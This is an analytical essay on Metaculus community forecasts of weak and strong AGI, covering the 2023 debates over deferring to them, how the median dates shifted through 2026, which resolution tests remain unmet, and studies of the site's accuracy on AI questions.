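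By March 2023, an anonymous commenter under Leong's post kept seeing the phrase "update all the way" used as an objection to people who were moving their predicted dates for AGI earlier. The objection was that insiders had used GPT-3 three years before, so everyone should have expected what followed. The commenter replied that most people had no way to check until the public releases.

*My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023*, a blog post from August 2023, explains why early access helped so few people. GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did, but only for users who knew how to word their requests. Everyone else saw it fail and assumed it lacked the ability. ChatGPT depended much less on careful wording, and the public mistook this convenience for a large gain in intelligence.

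Both sides were probably right about different people. Those who had worked with GPT-3 learned little from ChatGPT, and the weak-AGI median moved little during ChatGPT's first weeks, as one would expect if many active forecasters had that experience. But newcomers who first encountered a capable language model in December 2022 had good reason to change their minds then. Even the critic in the Bing Chat thread conceded that newcomers could reasonably react, and was frustrated only with the people who should have known better.

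### Should anyone defer to Metaculus?

Guy Raveh had a more basic objection. On 24 March, he downvoted Leong's EA Forum post because he thought Metaculus forecasts of AGI were no more reliable than chance. Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant, since spreading probability evenly over future years would surely do worse. Raveh replied the next day that the forecasts were no more informative than a coin toss between two periods in which AGI might come, and that he saw no natural default to compare them with.

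He had a point about the default. On a yes/no question, the obvious baseline for ignorance is always answering 50%, but a question about a date has no equivalent. An even spread from March 2023 to 2200, where the weak-AGI question's range ends, has its median in 2111, and a different end date would give a different median. The lack of a baseline is also a problem for Raveh's claim, because without one nobody can show that the forecasts are no better than it.

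Vasco Grilo gave evidence for and against relying on Metaculus the same evening. Epoch AI had given Metaculus a weight of 0.23 when it combined several judgement-based AGI forecasts, less than it gave Samotsvety but more than it gave three other sources. However, the Metaculus community's yes/no AI forecasts made a year ahead had scored about as badly as always answering 50%, though on only 13 questions. Mukobi regarded the dates as rough averages of informed opinion, useful for seeing how it had changed, and he agreed that readers should not simply defer to them.

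Forecasters with strong records also disagreed with each other, so a reader who wanted to defer to them had to choose which ones. Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% in January 2023. The superforecasters in the tournament that Hadshar describes had given about 1% for advanced AI by the same year. Differences in definition explain part of this thirtyfold gap, but hardly all of it.

Christopher King's complaint that the site's forecasts implied superintelligence would arrive before strong AGI also drew an objection from Teerth Aloke, who said the questions used different criteria. King replied that the criteria still required superintelligence to come no earlier than strong AGI. The mismatch was still there in October 2025. Metaculus then forecast weak AGI for October 2027 and strong AGI for June 2033, 68 months later, but it forecast only 32.8 months between weak AGI and superintelligence.

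These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. The forecast wait between weak AGI and superintelligence was heavily skewed toward long waits, with an interquartile range of 9 to 135 months. If the wait doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, a rough calculation puts the median date for superintelligence five to six years after the median date for weak AGI, even though the median wait is under three years. That is about the forecast date for strong AGI. The same effect may explain much of the mismatch King found in 2023, but the ranges needed to check this are missing.

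On 26 March 2023, titotal, an EA Forum user, challenged the crowd's forecast by predicting that there would be no AGI within ten years. Titotal expected companies to find many new uses for deep learning, the method behind these chatbots, and create a bubble like the dot-com boom. The bubble would deflate when people discovered that deep learning works poorly without gigantic data sets and is unsuitable where mistakes cause serious damage, as the slow progress of self-driving cars suggested. Titotal thought AGI was at least decades away and would need conceptual breakthroughs, several orders of magnitude more computing power, or both.

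Unlike most of the doubters, titotal predicted what would happen and by when. The prediction would still fall short of the standard that Jotto999 had set for Yudkowsky, since titotal gave no probability and no test for AGI. In November 2025, with more than seven years left before the deadline, another user, Yarrow Bouchard, commented that it was too early to judge the part about the bubble but that the prediction looked good so far.

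## How the early 2023 dates have held up

In March 2023 the median forecast for weak AGI was about mid-2025. That date has passed, and the question was still open in the latest available copy of its page, from the second half of 2026. The median for strong AGI, also in March 2023, was about 2033, and it has moved back and forth since. In early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, and that question was also open.

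The median is the date by which forecasters gave AGI even odds of arriving, so one missed median is weak evidence against the forecast. In about January 2023, the weak-AGI forecast gave a 41% chance of arrival after January 2029. The later forecasts, and the reasons the question stayed open, are better evidence of how well the early dates have held up.

### The medians after March 2023

| Date of reading | Weak-AGI median | Strong-AGI median | Forecasters | Recorded by |
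|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 747 (weak) | The Decoder |
| Around the start of 2025 | 11 December 2026 | None found | 1,554 (weak) | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | None found | 4 April 2030 | 1,499 (strong) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | None found | 1,663 (weak) | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | None found | 1,674 (weak) | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | About 1,700 and 1,800 | Metaculus |
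| March 2026 | None found | September 2032 | About 1,800 (strong) | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | About 1,700 and 1,900 | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | About 1,800 and 1,900 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | None found | 15 April 2030 | About 1,900 (strong) | Metaculus |

For three years, the forecast date for weak AGI moved about a year later each year. In March 2023 forecasters expected weak AGI in a little over two years. The expected wait was two and a half years that July and two years in June 2026, and it was never less than a year and a half in any reading in between. A forecaster who gave AGI the same chance of arriving every year would produce this pattern, so the slippage doesn't show that people lost confidence. But they didn't gain much confidence either, although AI improved enormously over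 those years. The expected wait fell to about a year only in the second half of 2026.

The strong-AGI date was less steady. It moved three years later between February and October 2025, then nearly three years earlier between June and December 2026. The site's count stayed at 1,900 forecasters through the second move, which is weak evidence that existing forecasters changed their minds. The count is rounded to the nearest hundred, so it could miss 60 newcomers, and the site gives half the total weight to the 60 or so most recent forecasts.

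The latest weak-AGI reading also has an oddly early lower quartile. A quarter of the probability lay before 23 September 2026. The copy dates from between late July and late October, so much of that quarter was on dates that were very close or already past. As in early 2023, the likely causes are old forecasts and people who think an existing system already qualifies.

### Why mid-2025 passed without a resolution

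In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated AI progress. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year before that deadline and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

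The weak-AGI question, however, requires AI to pass four specific tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that AI had passed three of them and that only the Atari game remained. The evidence is stronger for some of those three than for others.

Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so it is a matter of judgment whether this counts as a test "of the type" that would have won its silver prize. It seems close enough, though a strict reader could ask for longer conversations.

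Mollick named GPT-3 as the model that passed the pronoun puzzle test, which is wrong if the test is Winogrande. The Metaculus question requires 90%, and OpenAI reported Winogrande scores of about 78% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Current models very probably pass, but models reached that score years later than Mollick's version implies.

The SAT test is harder to judge because the question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. AI companies don't publish their training data, but a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than that. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, according to OpenAI, well above the roughly 600 required, and later models read images of exam pages without difficulty. A system that can prove new theorems presumably doesn't need memorised exam papers to pass, but a strict judge could still rule that every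 leading model fails the condition on training data.

The remaining test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, which specialised programs could play well by 2020. That year DeepMind presented Agent57, which beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari set. But Agent57 learned from tens of billions of frames, and the 100-hour limit on play allows only 21.6 million at 60 frames a second. It also only played Atari games, so it would have failed the "unified" condition even if it had learned within the limit.

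Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* opened when the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, and one trader bet against it, citing the Atari game and the "unified" condition. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through the screen, on games. Its author thought the Metaculus question "seems resolved in spirit" and that the Atari game was keeping it open. Operator struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, both handicaps in a game about jumping between ledges.

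Metaculus forecasters had also expected quicker progress on Montezuma's Revenge itself. The Metaculus question *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* requires an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes of play, a far stricter limit than 100 hours. The median forecast was July 2025 in a copy from December 2024 and January 2026 in a later copy. Only about 60 people had forecast on it.

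In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug published a run in which OpenAI's Astra model played the game. It is unclear whether Astra explored all 24 rooms, and it paused to reason during play. The pauses could disqualify the run if "the equivalent of" 100 hours means the system has to play at normal speed, but not if only time inside the game counts. The model's general ability to work out unfamiliar games is less in doubt. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, with software that let the model carry its own notes forward.

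The question's judges do not appear to have ruled on Krug's run. If they accept a system announced in September 2026, the March 2023 median will have been about 15 months too early, a small error for a forecast of this kind. If they wait for a run at normal speed, the error will keep growing for reasons that have little to do with AI's capabilities.

Companies also have little reason to train a leading model on a 1984 video game and document the result to meet a forecasting site's requirements. David Johnston, the forecaster who moved his forecast to 2026 after Gato, had worried about this and may have dropped the worry too soon.

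### The robotics test on the strong-AGI question

The strong-AGI criteria have a similar bottleneck. AI has probably met two of the four. OpenAI's o1 model scored above 90% on the MMLU knowledge test in 2024. No result has turned up for the interview-level APPS problems under the strict first-answer rule, but AI has done well on harder programming problems. Todd had forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of contest problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 53% a year early. No system is yet known to have passed a two-hour adversarial Turing test with pictures and sound, or to have assembled the model car.

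Critics object that requiring the system to assemble a model car makes the question too strict. An AI system that could do any desk job, including the research needed to build better AI, would transform the economy but still fail the test if robot hands were clumsy with small screws. In their view, the strong-AGI date is a forecast about robotics, and the question's title is misleading.

AI can't be more likely to pass all four tests by a given day than to pass the three that don't involve the car. Suppose forecasters give the three a 75% chance by April 2030 and, if AI passes them, give the car a two-in-three chance by the same day. All four then have a 50% chance, so the published median is April 2030, while the median for the three alone is earlier. How much earlier depends on the rest of the curve, which the site doesn't break down by test. If forecasters took the car seriously, the March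 2023 median of about 2033 was therefore later than their estimate would have been for AGI that works only through a computer.

It is doubtful that all the forecasters were answering the strong question as written, with its robotics requirement. In December 2026 the "key factors" that Metaculus displayed for it included a war over Taiwan, regulation of AI companies, limits on chip exports, and an article arguing that an "intelligence explosion" would still come in 2027. None of the displayed factors concerned robots. The median date also moved nearly three years earlier during a half-year in which the most striking AI news came from mathematics. Forecasters may have reasoned that better AI would soon fix robotics, which is a reasonable argument. Or they may have been answering the question's headline, in which case the robotics objection is much weaker and the date is closer to a forecast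 of AGI in the ordinary sense.

Others find the question too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gives the example of a rigid system that passes all the tests but cannot develop new abilities for itself. Traders put the chance at 76% that its author would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The market was tiny, and its outcome depends on one person's judgement. Still, the two complaints are compatible, because the tests could require too much manual skill and too little ability to learn.

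### How accurate Metaculus has been on AI

Researchers have scored the site's AI forecasts several times, with middling results. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. On 41 yes/no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, the forecasts implied about 17 successes, but there were 11. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of a result that low would have been 2.5%. As Dillon pointed out, progress in AI affects many questions at once, so the true chance was higher.

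Dillon's 41 questions about dates are more relevant here. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. This is weak evidence of a bias towards late dates, because most of the questions run for decades and only early events could have been observed so far. Dillon therefore also counted the questions that should have resolved by then. Eleven had at least a 25% chance of having done so. Using the middle of each probability band, about seven of those eleven should have resolved, but only four had. This suggests that forecasters expected events too soon, though the numbers are very small.

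Metaculus staff judged the site's AI forecasts more favourably in 2023, partly in reply to a claim that the forecasts were near chance. The staff reported an average squared error of 0.207 on 64 yes/no questions, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. In their simulations, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so some of the mediocre score may reflect hard questions.

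On questions about numbers and dates, the community clearly beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range. For each possible date, the error measure squares the error in the forecast probability that the event has happened by then, and it averages the results over all dates. This comparison makes forecasts look better than they are when the range is very wide. Suppose weak AGI arrives in January 2028 and the question uses a linear scale from 2020 to 2200. An even spread would score about 0.29. Someone who had put all their probability on January 2050 would be wrong by 22 years but would score 0.12, easily beating the even spread.

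Open Philanthropy examined a Metaculus prize tournament in which 69 of 111 AI questions had resolved by June 2023. Metaculus's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, only narrowly beat a forecast that spread probability evenly across the possible answers. About 70% of the weighted forecasts did better than the even spread, but their average score was a third of the site's usual one. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

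That split may explain why forecasters underestimated benchmark progress, as Todd also found, but expected weak AGI too early. Benchmark scores rise whenever a company releases a better model. A milestone with special conditions requires somebody to attempt it and report the result, and Dillon noted cases where a result was low apparently because nobody had tried. The weak-AGI question combines both kinds of forecast, and the second kind has determined the date.

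None of these studies tests a forecast ten years out. Half of Dillon's yes/no questions resolved within 77 days. Open Philanthropy found no clear loss of accuracy at longer horizons, but it compared questions resolving in under a year with questions resolving in about two. A forecaster can do well over a few months by extending the latest trend, but a ten-year forecast depends on whether that trend lasts. Sixty questions that all resolve within the same two years provide roughly one test of that, because a single surprise about the pace of AI affects most of them together.

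*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* found that AI forecasts tended to be less accurate when they had moved a lot without becoming correspondingly more certain. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and was one of several the study tested. But the strong-AGI date fit this pattern between February and October 2025, when its median moved three years later and its interquartile range widened from eleven and a half years to more than sixteen.
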